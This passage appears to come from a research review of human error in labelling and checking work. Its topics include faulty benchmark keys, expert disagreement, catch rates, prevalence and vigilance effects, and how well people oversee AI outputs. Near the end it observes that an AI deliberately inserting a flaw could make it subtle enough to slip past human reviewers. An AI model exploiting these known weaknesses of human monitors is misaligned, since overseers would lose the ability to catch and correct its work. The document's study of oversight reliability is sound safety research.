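Another reason is that builders of difficult tests often keep only the questions that current AI models get wrong, and a question with a wrong key easily passes that filter. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models answer 90% of the sound ones correctly. Of every 1,000 submissions, the filter keeps 95 of the 950 sound questions and practically all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 34%. FutureHouse likewise blames the errors in Humanity's Last Exam on the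 incentive behind the test.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a mathematics test, used a mild version of this filter, under which a question qualified if at most three of five models solved it. Contributors also had to write out a full solution, solely to make them think the problem through. Neither the models nor the other contributors would see it at that stage. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake in the contributor's own answer. More errors came to light after contributors could read one another's questions and solutions. The organisers give no error rate, but the exercise suggests that question writers can find some of the errors in their answer keys themselves.

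People who write answer keys can't find an error they all share. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes many keys based on a misreading of "constant rate". If a machine loses value at a constant rate of 10% a year, the loss compounds, so the machine keeps 81% of its value after two years. Under the misreading, it loses 10% of its original value each year, which would leave 80%.

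The same work separates wrong keys and ambiguous questions from errors in automatic grading, which involve no human judgment of the item. For example, a grader may reject "4.00" because the key is "4". Anyone who compares answers with a key by machine should rule out such errors before concluding that the key or the judge is wrong.

### Judgments that have no answer key

No answer key exists for many judgments that AI developers need, such as which of two research plans is better. The usual substitute is agreement with other experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this agreement for proposals in AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

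Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely above chance. The study's better-known figure, an estimated 77% for humans, applies to a much smaller set of clearer comparisons. The team kept a pair only if one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. It also limited how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, with the confident researcher's preference as the reference answer.

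Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. The team therefore took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the reference in 77% of the 85 pairs that allowed a comparison. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals. Both samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the 77% figure runs from about 67% to 85%, and the real uncertainty is greater because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

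Baig and colleagues found that overall agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 53% before it and 49% after. Agreement improved only for strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and these made up less than a fifth of the total. Talking may have brought the two partners closer to each other but not to other researchers. To get reliable verdicts on questions like these, an overseer might have to discard most of the judgments.

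Turning these agreement rates into accuracy requires strong assumptions. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and two judges each find it independently with probability p. The probability that they agree, because both are right or both are wrong, is p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 77% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%, and agreement of 53% to about 62%. If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy is lower than this. They may well do so, since all ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre.

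A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little to form a considered opinion. The schedule did average ten minutes each, with 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. The study is therefore better evidence about quick expert judgment than about what the same people could do with a day.

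### How much of the disagreement is error?

Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort the causes of disagreement that came up in transcripts of the recorded discussions, which gives a partial answer.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer its prompt | 5% |
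| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

In 26% of the disagreements, one of the judges made an error, either by misreading the material or by not knowing about earlier work. Unclear material accounts for another 11%. The largest share, 44%, comes from different expectations and different priorities. Different priorities involve no error. When two people expect different results from an experiment, one of them may well be wrong, but nobody can tell which until someone runs it.

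So for this task, between a quarter and a half of the disagreement could be ordinary error, depending on how one counts the conflicting expectations. More careful reading would remove only the 17%. The share will differ for other tasks. In the ImageNet audit, where the question was what a picture shows, workers settled on the alternative label or "neither" for 59% of the labels counted as errors. For the film reviews, the figure was 24%.

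### Labels that come from a language model

Crowd workers can now submit a language model's answer as their own, which can replace random errors with shared ones. If five workers consult the same model, their answers amount to one opinion. Even different models are poor substitutes for different people, because they can make the same mistakes. In *From Small to Large*, all twelve models missed the same 107 medical questions, and on 94 of those at least eight gave the same wrong answer.

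The auditor upheld a complaint against the answer key in 59 of the 94 cases. In the other 35, the auditor upheld no complaint, and most of the models had given the same wrong answer. A panel of workers who relied on those models would have almost unanimously given that wrong answer too.

If a developer tests a model against labels that workers got from a similar model, the tested model's score goes up because the two models share errors. Anyone who uses those labels to estimate human accuracy would instead be measuring the accuracy of the model that produced them.

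### Rates by task

The rates below have different denominators, and several come from samples that auditors chose because they expected trouble.

| Task | Who judged | How checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling items in ten test sets | Crowd workers and automated processes | Northcutt and colleagues: five crowd workers reviewed flagged items | At least 3.3% of labels wrong on average |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | As above | Experts reviewed flagged and unflagged images | About 20% of labels faulty, or 9% if correct but incomplete labels are left out |
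| Listing acceptable labels for ImageNet photographs | An earlier expert panel | Vasudevan and colleagues: five experts reviewed a classifier's apparent mistakes | 44% of 676 apparent mistakes were correct, unclear or due to a bad reference label |
| Writing FrontierMath problems and answers | Expert mathematicians | Epoch AI: AI-assisted review, then corrections | 42% of problems had errors |
| Writing chemistry and biology questions for Humanity's Last Exam | Question writers, with brief expert review | FutureHouse: experts and AI compared answers with published research | 29% of answers contradicted |
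| Writing keys for statistics exams | Exam authors | *Beyond Accuracy*: manual review where at most one model matched the key | At least 2.7% of 73 keys wrong |
| Writing keys for medical questions | Question writers | *From Small to Large*: two-stage AI audit, mostly of disputed questions | 20% of 612 keys faulted |
| Ranking two food products | Untrained panelists | *TasteBench*: comparison with the rest of the panel | 35% of pairs in disagreement for the median panelist |
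| Choosing the better of two safety proposals | AI safety researchers working alone | Baig and colleagues: comparison with other researchers | 47% of pairs in disagreement |
| The same, for 92 pairs selected for clarity | AI safety researchers after discussion | Comparison with researchers outside the discussion | 23% of pairs in disagreement |

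## How often do people miss errors when they check work?

People who check finished work by reading through it often miss about half of the errors. Doing the work correctly is easier. According to Panko, people write 95 to 98% of spreadsheet formulas correctly, but inspectors find only 50 to 60% of the errors that experimenters plant in a spreadsheet.

These percentages have different denominators, so the error rate after the check is a more useful measure. If 3% of formulas are wrong and an inspector finds 55% of those, about 1.4% are still wrong. Checking every cell therefore roughly halves the error rate.

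### Text, code and spreadsheets

Panko's 2008 review gives these catch rates for people working alone. The inspectors looked at every word, line or formula, so they had looked at the errors they missed.

| What the person checks | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Misspellings that are not words ("ther" for "there") | 85–95% |
| Wrong words that are real words ("love" for "live") | about 70% |
| Lines of computer code | 40–60% |
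| Spreadsheets with planted errors | 50–60% |

Panko's 2016 review reports lower catch rates for proofreaders, at 81% for simple spelling errors and 66% for more complex ones, and much lower rates for software inspectors, at 20 to 40%. It reports 60% for spreadsheets, from nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Panko doesn't reconcile the two ranges for software, so anyone relying on a single code reviewer should allow for a catch rate as low as 20%. Software companies use groups instead, which find 70 to 80% of errors according to the 2008 figures.

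People are more likely to miss an error in a long word or formula than in a short one. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, experienced spreadsheet users finished their inspections sooner than others but found no more errors.

Most spreadsheet experiments use planted errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Aurigemma and Panko tested this in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), using 44 spreadsheets with 97 errors that business students had made while projecting a company's income. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet, knowing only that it might contain errors. They found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%, about the same share as in experiments with planted errors.

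Software did far worse on the natural errors. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run two error-flagging tools on the same spreadsheets, and the tools usefully flagged an error in only 5 of 970 opportunities. In an earlier study with planted errors, similar tools had scored between 27% and 84%. Planted errors gave a fair picture of how well human inspectors perform but greatly overstated the software's performance, because the people planting them had mostly chosen kinds the software looks for.

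### Errors that leave nothing to see

The students found 69% of the slips but only 48% of the mistakes, in which the author had planned the wrong formula. Mistakes tend to look like normal work, since the author typed exactly what they meant to type. The published breakdown covers all 97 errors but only 50 of the 54 detections.

Omissions are among the hardest errors to catch. Panko's rough estimates put the catch rate at 85 to 99% for slips, 40 to 60% for wrong formulas and about zero for errors in the design of the whole model, which include leaving something out. In one of his experiments, the instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days to build a wall, which makes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour. Many participants left out one of the three numbers. Leaving out the crew size gives 3 × 8 = 24 hours, and that formula looks fine on its own. To find the error, a checker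 has to go back to the instructions and work out what the formula should contain. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment faced the same difficulty when they accepted arguments that lacked a key piece of evidence.

Other evidence suggests that people don't always find omissions harder to catch. In a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, 65 spreadsheet users looked for 15 planted errors and found 37% of them on average. The error they caught most often, at 58%, was a formula that omitted a variable. In a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of factual errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Omissions are probably hardest to catch when nothing on the page shows that something is missing. A missing variable may stand out when the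 spreadsheet has a labelled row for it, and a physician who has the patient's question can see that the reply doesn't answer it.

### Checking an AI judge's ratings

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how well people check the scores of an AI judge that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

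The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points from the original. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. After discarding planted errors that nobody could verify from the video, they compared the remaining 26 with 80 scores within a point of the reference answer. They counted a score as rejected if the expert rated their agreement with it at 1 or 2.

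The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Bigger errors were easier to catch.

| Distance between planted score and original | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

A four-point error turns the worst possible score into the best or the reverse, and the experts still let 45% of these through.

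The reference answers were not very firm, because a single researcher settled them after reading the AI's comments, and the experts' own first scores agreed only moderately with one another. Some of the 10% counted as false alarms may therefore be reasonable disagreement. The 44% may also overstate the rate for errors that require specialist knowledge, since the researchers screened those out. One biology video already contained such an error. Its narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI judge flagged the error.

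Experts often rejected the AI's score without changing their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. The 12 experts each rated 26 planted errors, giving 312 ratings. They rejected the AI's score in about 137 of these but revised their own in only about 66, so at least half of the rejections led to no revision. An expert who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to keep their own score, though Dong and colleagues present the missing revisions as a gap between noticing an error and acting on it. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the reference answer. An oversight scheme that stored only the experts' final scores would lose most of the evidence that they distrusted the AI's.

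### Bugs inserted into code

OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind on AI-written code, using models that are now several generations old. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors checked their bugs against an AI critic and made them trickier if the critic found them too easily. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python programming experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example.

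The contractors caught substantially fewer of the bugs than either ordinary ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write reviews. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to spot.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft review wrote more comprehensive reviews than those working alone. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic did by itself and reported fewer imaginary ones. But in another test, where contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct without running the code, the critic's comments made no significant difference, apparently because the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

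McAleese and colleagues also rechecked answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Contractors who saw CriticGPT's reviews agreed that 24% of the answers it flagged deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without CriticGPT's help, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The comparison exaggerates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% excludes answers in which it flagged no problems. Still, it suggests that a second person can miss many of the problems the first one missed.

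OpenAI's later work moved from helping contractors rate short answers to reviewing real software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment. Its successor could read a whole codebase and run the code, which let it catch more critical bugs with fewer false alarms. The developers let it miss some bugs it could have caught to reduce false alarms further, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

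Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of an AI reviewer's comments. That figure indicates how often the comments were useful, not how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues measured the share of known bugs it caught, which was consistently higher in code written by people than in code written by OpenAI's own model. Somebody had already noticed those bugs, so the test reveals little about the ones that both people and AI overlook. The researchers also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

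### Separating ability from caution

A checker can raise their catch rate without getting better at the task, by rejecting more items. Signal detection theory distinguishes a checker's skill from their readiness to reject. It assumes that every item produces some suspicion in the checker. Wrong items produce more on average, but the amounts vary, and some correct items produce more than some wrong ones. The checker rejects an item when suspicion passes a threshold.

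Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong items and for right ones. The decision threshold, written c, measures how much suspicion the judge requires before rejecting an item. It is zero at the midpoint between the two averages and positive for a judge who is reluctant to reject. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, both numbers follow from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

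d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the experts in *EduPanel*, z(0.44) = −0.15 and z(0.10) = −1.28, so

d′ = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

c = −½ × (−0.15 − 1.28) = 0.72.

The experts could tell correct scores from incorrect ones moderately well, but leaned toward accepting the AI's scores. With d′ at 1.13, the model predicts that a randomly chosen planted error should arouse more suspicion than a randomly chosen correct score 79% of the time. In Dong and colleagues' data, the figure was 77%.

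The next table shows what the same experts could achieve if they moved their threshold while their sensitivity stayed the same.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| As observed (c = 0.72) | 44% | 10% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 71% | 29% |
| Low enough to catch 90% | 90% | 56% |

Telling these experts to be stricter could therefore raise the catch rate to 90%, but they would then also reject more than half of the AI's correct scores. To catch 90% of errors with few false alarms, they would need greater sensitivity, which might come from better evidence, more knowledge or easier questions. Larger errors are also easier to detect. At the same 10% false-alarm rate, d′ is 0.73 for two-point errors and 1.41 for four-point errors.

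### Rare errors and the prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied the share of images that contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images had one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

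The main explanation is that people who seldom see a target come to expect none, and they raise their threshold, the amount of evidence they require before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Thresholds were much higher when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations of the variation between people. Sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

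A higher threshold can be the right choice. Suppose 1% of items are wrong and a judge with the *EduPanel* experts' sensitivity (a d′ of 1.13) wants to make as few errors as possible. The judge should reject an item only if it is more likely wrong than right, which takes evidence strong enough to overcome odds of 99 to 1. A judge with that sensitivity will almost never see such evidence, so the best policy is to accept nearly everything and be right 99% of the time. That policy is bad only because a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the best threshold is neutral again.

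People may also miss some targets because they stop looking too soon. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, many misses happen because the searcher never looks at the target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* instead attributes the effect in moving displays to the amount of evidence that people need to identify a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Some misses are also slips, because a person who has pressed "no" a hundred times in a row may press it again before they can stop.

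### Beyond the laboratory

Training does not protect people from the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards among the groups affected. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Professionals also look for much rarer targets than most experiments use. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the prevalence in breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, whereas most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined had targets in 2 to 5% of images.

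People who label data for AI also show this effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed targets more often when fewer images contained one. In one experiment where 10% of images contained a target, combining more people's answers raised the miss rate because most people missed the same targets.

The threshold shift is stronger when people are told after each item whether they were right, presumably because they learn from a long run of confirmed "no" answers that targets are rare. In experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, the shift disappeared without feedback. In some sorting tasks, people who get no feedback do the opposite and widen their idea of what counts as a target as targets become rare. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem for real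 work, where people seldom learn about their errors promptly.

### Attempted remedies

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. In that one, they inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common and gave feedback only during the bursts. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect from a lower threshold for reporting a target.

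Several later remedies work similarly. False feedback tells people that they have missed targets when they haven't. In a mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual bias and made people too ready to report cancer. Paying more for rare targets also helps, though *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence influenced people more than reward did. Known targets can also be added to the stream, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this detected no more cancers than the existing practice of having two people read each scan.

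A scheme for overseeing AI could copy the bursts by planting errors among real outputs and telling judges at once when they miss one. This would probably lower their thresholds for flagging an error, and the scheme would have to handle the extra false alarms. It would do little for errors that the judges cannot recognise, since the feedback mainly teaches them how often to be suspicious.

### Does a more accurate AI make its errors harder to catch?

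Some researchers argue that human checking gets weaker as AI improves. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as it becomes more accurate. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that must review AI-written submissions, Naito (2026) adds that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. Subtler errors would lower reviewers' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell errors from correct work, while rarer errors would raise their threshold, meaning how much evidence they need before flagging one.

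The evidence that people miss more when targets are rare is strong for visual search and thinner for reading arguments or code. In *EduPanel*, about a quarter of the scores that the researchers analysed were planted errors, so people may catch fewer than 44% of the mistakes made by an AI judge that seldom errs. In visual search, misses rose from 7% to 30%, which implies that the threshold for reporting a target rose by 0.95 standard deviations if sensitivity stayed constant. As a rough estimate, a shift half that size would reduce the *EduPanel* experts' catch rate from 44% to about 27%, and their false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%. Without feedback, though, their threshold might hardly move.

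*EduPanel* shows that people catch fewer small errors than large ones, and improvements to an AI system may remove the obvious errors first. Missing the remaining errors would matter less if they were also minor, but subtle errors can be serious. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted were harder for people to catch than the ones that contractors had previously found in ChatGPT's code, and they were also more severe on average. Part of the difference in difficulty is due to selection, because the second group included only bugs that someone had already caught.

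Even if both effects are real, a more accurate AI normally leaves fewer missed errors in each batch of work. In Wolfe's experiment, when half of the images contained a target, 3.5% of all images had a missed target (50% × 7%), compared with 0.3% when 1% of images contained one (1% × 30%). Similarly, if 10% of AI outputs are wrong and judges catch 44% of the errors, 5.6% of all outputs are missed errors. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, missed errors cannot exceed 1% of outputs, even if the judges catch nothing.

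That reassurance depends on the volume of work staying the same. Naito points out that the number of undetected errors also grows with the number of outputs. If an AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while people use it for ten times as many tasks, it makes the same number of errors. If the catch rate also drops from 44% to 27%, people miss 73 of every 100 errors instead of 56.

The value of a human check also depends on its purpose. People who want a generally reliable product benefit when the AI improves, even if its human checkers become less useful. But anyone relying on those checkers to stop a rare, disastrous output needs to know how often they catch that kind of output. An AI that introduced a flaw deliberately could make it as subtle as its abilities allowed, so its low rate of accidental errors would offer little protection.

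## How much do time limits, fatigue and pay change error rates?

In experiments, more time, shorter shifts and better pay have each reduced the errors people make when they don't look carefully enough. None of these does much for people who have misunderstood the problem. The best evidence comes from studies in which the researchers assigned people to conditions. Correlations are a poor guide because hard items take longer and careful people may choose different work.

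### Time limits

People tend to make more errors when they answer faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The usual explanation is that a judge gathers evidence until the balance in favour of one option reaches a threshold, then answers, and that a judge in a hurry sets a lower threshold. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question as soon as the odds reach 9 to 1 will be wrong 10% of the time, compared with 1% for someone who waits for 99 to 1.

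In the simplest version of this model, the average time needed to reach an error rate e is proportional to

(1 − 2e) × ln((1 − e)/e).

The formula gives relative decision times of 1.8 for an error rate of 10%, 4.5 for 1% and 6.9 for 0.1%. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% takes about two and a half times as long, and cutting them further to 0.1% takes about 50% longer than that. But the formula assumes that useful evidence keeps arriving. Once a judge has seen everything in a photograph, more time doesn't help. If the judge has misread the question, the evidence may favour the wrong answer, and in that case more time makes an error more likely.

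In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 crowd workers to see photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Each worker sorted 250 photographs into ten breeds, with no time limit for answering after the photograph disappeared. All of them had first studied examples of every breed and passed a test, so few were likely to have been confused about the task.

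| Viewing time | Error rate, all photographs | Error rate when the dog was small in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 11.7% | 31% |
| 1 second | 2.2% | 5% |
| 2.5 seconds | 4.0% | 12% |

(The middle column counts two terriers that workers often confused as one breed.)

Showing the picture for one second instead of 0.1 seconds removed about four-fifths of the errors, but extending it to 2.5 seconds did not help further. Lim and colleagues suggest that the workers with 2.5 seconds did slightly worse because they were bored. They couldn't answer until the picture disappeared, and four of them complained about the slow pace. With only ten people per group, one or two careless workers could also explain the difference.

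Most errors in the 0.1-second group were random. When three workers from that group reached the required majority, their label was right 99.6% of the time, but they reached it on only 161 of the 250 photographs.

There is weaker evidence that a one-second limit does no harm compared with no limit. Lim and colleagues found similar accuracy in an earlier study without a limit, but that study used blurrier pictures, easier categories and a different crowdsourcing platform. They also cite an experiment by Wu and Xie in which a time limit did not worsen people's online searches overall and reduced distracted browsing. In another, by Walczyk and colleagues, students understood a text better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure. In some studies, judges have three to ten minutes to evaluate an AI system's answer. They have to read and reason, so results from brief looks at pictures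 of dogs may not apply to them.

In the earlier study, which had no time limit, 95% of workers spent longer on the images they got wrong than on those they got right. Difficult images both take longer and produce more mistakes, so the extra time didn't necessarily cause the errors.

*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) analysed about 23,000 judgments on whether a web address matched a name in a news article. Very fast and very slow judgments were both less accurate. American workers were most accurate when they took between 80 and 1,500 seconds, and Indian workers when they took between 80 and 600. The fastest workers may not have looked properly, and some of the slowest had probably left the task open while doing something else.

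The relationship between speed and accuracy varied by item. Of the 13 items with enough data, slower workers were significantly more accurate on three and significantly less accurate on two. Chance alone would produce about one significant result. A worker might have to open the page to judge a link for "Southern Avenue", but the address alone is enough to judge a link for "Switzerland", and the best judgments on that item took 5 to 20 seconds. Discarding every quick answer would therefore remove good judgments on easy items.

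### Fatigue

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces research on long monitoring tasks to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators on aircraft were missing German submarines. In his experiments, people detected fewer signals the longer they watched, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that the decline was robust after the first half hour. Mackworth could reduce or eliminate it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

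How large the decline is and how soon it starts depend on the task. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* notes that researchers usually study it in sessions of 40 minutes to several hours. It can also appear within minutes. For *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) gave 595 students a nine-minute test. Characters flashed on a patterned background about once a second, and the students had to press a key for an O-shaped character but not for a D or a backward D. One character in six was O-shaped.

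The students worked in five blocks with ten-second breaks between them. Half saw their accuracy for the previous block during each break, and the others saw only a countdown. The researchers assigned students to the two groups by odd or even identification number, which is close to random. Without feedback, students caught about 3 percentage points fewer targets in each successive block, or 13 points fewer by the end. With feedback, they lost less than 1 point per block. If someone starts by catching 85% of targets, a 13-point drop nearly doubles their misses, from 15% to 28%.

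Researchers have argued since the early 1960s about what changes as people tire. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments by Broadbent and Gregory in which people became more reluctant to report a signal but could still tell signals from background as well as before. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people did get worse at telling them apart. One proposed explanation is that this ability declines mainly when items arrive quickly, while on slower tasks people mostly become more reluctant to report. The students' results fit this explanation, because items came quickly and detections fell without a matching fall in false alarms. If the students had only become more cautious, both would have fallen.

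Another possibility is that people stop watching for a while. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, so both detections and false alarms fall. In the totals for a whole session, this can look like a higher threshold and lower sensitivity. Sensitivity is also hard to measure when people raise very few false alarms, as in many of these studies.

The cause of the decline is also disputed. One theory is that sustained attention uses up a limited resource that only rest can restore. Other researchers think people still have the capacity to attend but gradually give more of it to their own thoughts, because the task offers little reward. Robison and colleagues argue that their result counts against depletion, since both groups had equally short breaks and seeing a percentage on a screen can't restore a used-up resource. Their argument is persuasive for a nine-minute test, but people may still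 become exhausted over several hours. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude that no single theory explains all the evidence, although studies in the collection they edited found that motivation and interest slowed the decline.

A person who watches an AI agent's actions for a rare violation is doing this kind of work. Someone who labels a queue of items has to answer each one, which may make it harder to lose attention. Lim and colleagues saw no general decline in performance over 250 photographs among the workers whose progress they plotted, though two of those who saw each photograph for 0.1 seconds got worse partway through. The sessions lasted less than an hour, so they are weak evidence about performance at the end of a working day.

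### Very large bonuses and reasoning errors

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people reason better when a lot of money is at stake. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi and randomly assigned sessions to offer a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of about $120. The students also answered questions without a bonus, but always before the paid ones, so the comparison between paid and unpaid answers is less reliable.

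In one problem, 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. The students had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Among 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 without it. The answer is therefore 8 in 103, or about 7.8%, but most people give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is.

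In another problem, four cards show a 3, an 8, green and brown, and someone says that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The students had to turn over only the cards that could prove this wrong, the 8 and the brown one. The Cognitive Reflection Test consisted of two questions with tempting wrong answers, the bat-and-ball question and a similar one about nurses.

The error rates below follow from Enke and colleagues' estimates.

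| Task | Extra time with the $130 bonus | Error rate, $1.30 bonus | Error rate, $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 62% | 52% |
| Screening and a similar problem, in percentages | 47% | 89% | 92% |
| The same, in counts of people with a diagram | 52% | 75% | 68% |
| Card problem, numbers and colours | 30% | 81% | 86% |
| Card problem, drinkers' ages in a bar | 28% | 41% | 38% |

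With the larger bonus, the students spent 39% longer on their answers on average. But only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant, and error rates still ranged from about 40% to 90%. The larger bonus also did not reduce anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Economists and students surveyed by Enke and colleagues had predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter.

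The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the two abstract problems. It could not rule out gains of 18 points on the screening problem with counts or 14 points on the bar problem, so money may help somewhat when a problem is easier to grasp.

Changing how a problem was presented made more difference than multiplying the bonus by a hundred. The card problem about ages has the same logic as the abstract one about colours. The students had to find out whether anyone under 18 was drinking alcohol, and most correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. With the smaller bonus, their error rate was 41%, compared with 81% for the abstract problem.

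### Pay for crowd work

Bonuses have worked better on simpler but laborious tasks. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) offered 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers base pay of 50 cents to proofread an article in which the researchers had planted 20 typing errors. Workers who could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the errors that others found caught 1.3 more errors on average, raising the catch rate by 6.5 percentage points.

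A 5-cent bonus made little or no difference, but across the amounts tested, each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found. Workers did better when they had to find 25% of the errors that others found, but not clearly better when they had to find all of them, perhaps because some gave up.

Ho and colleagues ran similar experiments on three other tasks. A bonus helped workers decide whether pairs of pictures were identical. It made no significant difference when they transcribed handwriting, but they already got 95.2% of the words right without it, so they had little room to improve. They had more room to improve with heavily accented speech, where they got only 75.4% of the words right, but none of three bonus schemes helped. Most workers probably couldn't make out the remaining words however hard they listened.

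Studies disagree about whether a higher flat payment improves quality. Mason and Watts found that it led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better, and several other studies also found no gain in quality. But in Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment, an unconditional extra dollar helped as much as a bonus for good work. The researchers think workers feared that the requester would reject poor work, and tried harder when they had more pay to lose. Workers found 1.5 fewer errors when they were guaranteed their basic pay for finding just one error, which fits this explanation.

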